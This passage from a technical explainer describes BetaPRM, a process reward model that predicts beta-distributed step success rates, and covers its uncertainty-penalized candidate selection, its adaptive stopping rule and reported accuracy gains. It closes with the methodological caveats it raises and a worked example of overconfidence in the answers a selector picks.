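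For μ = 0.8, σ is 0.18 if κ = 4 and 0.04 if κ = 99.

The training data record how many of 16 completions succeeded from each step. If 12 succeeded, ordinary training would treat 0.75 as the true success rate, although another 16 completions might give a different count. BetaPRM instead learns to make the observed count K likely:

P(K) = (16 choose K) × B(K + μκ, 16 − K + (1 − μ)κ) ÷ B(μκ, (1 − μ)κ),

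where B is the beta function. A confident prediction far from the observed count incurs a large loss, while a less confident one incurs a smaller loss. An additional penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from the observed success rate. Leaving out this penalty lowered best-of-16 accuracy by an average of 1.0 point.

σ measures how uncertain BetaPRM is about the share of continuations that will succeed, so a low σ doesn't mean that a solution is likely to be right. If BetaPRM is certain that half of all continuations will succeed, σ is close to 0, but μ is 0.5 and any one continuation is as likely to fail as to succeed.

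For selection, BetaPRM uses the mean with a penalty for uncertain steps:

score = average μ − λ × (share of steps with σ above τ).

Suppose one candidate has an average μ of 0.85 but 40% of its steps are uncertain, while another averages 0.80 with no uncertain steps. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 0.65 and the second 0.80, so the second now ranks higher.

The experiments used mathematics problems with images, and InternVL2.5-8B generated 16 candidates for each problem. Compared with an ordinary PRM that ranks by the mean, BetaPRM raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model.

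These gains can't be attributed to the new aggregation rule alone, because the two PRMs also had different training objectives. Ranking BetaPRM's candidates by average μ without the penalty would isolate the rule's effect, but the paper doesn't report that result. The team also chose λ and τ from 15 combinations, and the paper doesn't say which problems they used to choose them. If they used the test problems, the gains are somewhat inflated, since the ordinary PRM had no such settings to tune.

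The same reliability estimates can determine when to stop generating. The method starts with four candidates and gives each a score S, the average of μ − 0.5σ over its steps. It also calculates U, the average σ. Generation stops when the best candidate's lower limit, S − 0.3U, is higher than every other candidate's upper limit, S + 0.3U. For example, a candidate with S = 0.85 and U = 0.05 has a lower limit of 0.835. If its closest rival has S = 0.80 and U = 0.08, the rival's upper limit is 0.824, so generation stops. Otherwise, the method cuts off a strong rival at a weak or uncertain step and generates four new continuations from there. It repeats this until the stopping rule is met or it has 16 candidates.

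Compared with always generating 16 candidates, this saved 17% to 34% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points across two PRMs and four benchmarks. When an ordinary PRM controlled the process, with √(μ × (1 − μ)) as its measure of uncertainty, average accuracy was about 2 points lower than with BetaPRM. The process also used fewer tokens with BetaPRM's learned estimate in seven of the eight comparisons.

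BetaPRM is therefore evidence that uncertainty about individual scores can help with selection. The paper doesn't report AUROC or calibration for whole trajectories, so it doesn't show whether the penalized mean is also a good estimate of the probability that a given solution is correct.

### Confidence in the selected answer

Some applications use the scores first to choose a candidate, then to estimate how likely it is to be right. Even if the scores are well calibrated over all candidates, they can still be too high for the chosen ones, because selection favours candidates that the scorer has overrated.

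Suppose half of the problems are easy and all their candidates are correct, while the other half are hard and all their candidates are wrong. On easy problems, the scorer gives 0.8 to 80% of candidates and 0.2 to the rest. On hard problems, it gives 0.8 to 20% of candidates and 0.2 to the rest. Across all candidates, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 80% of those scored 0.8 are correct and 20% of those scored 0.2 are correct.

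With eight candidates per problem, the highest score is 0.8 on almost all easy problems and on 83% of hard ones. Only 55% of selected answers with that score are correct.

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports selection accuracy, AUROC and calibration over all candidates, and separate calibration errors and Brier scores for the selected answers. A comparison of aggregation rules could use the same measures with a fixed number of candidates, since a larger pool gives the scorer more chances to overrate a wrong answer.
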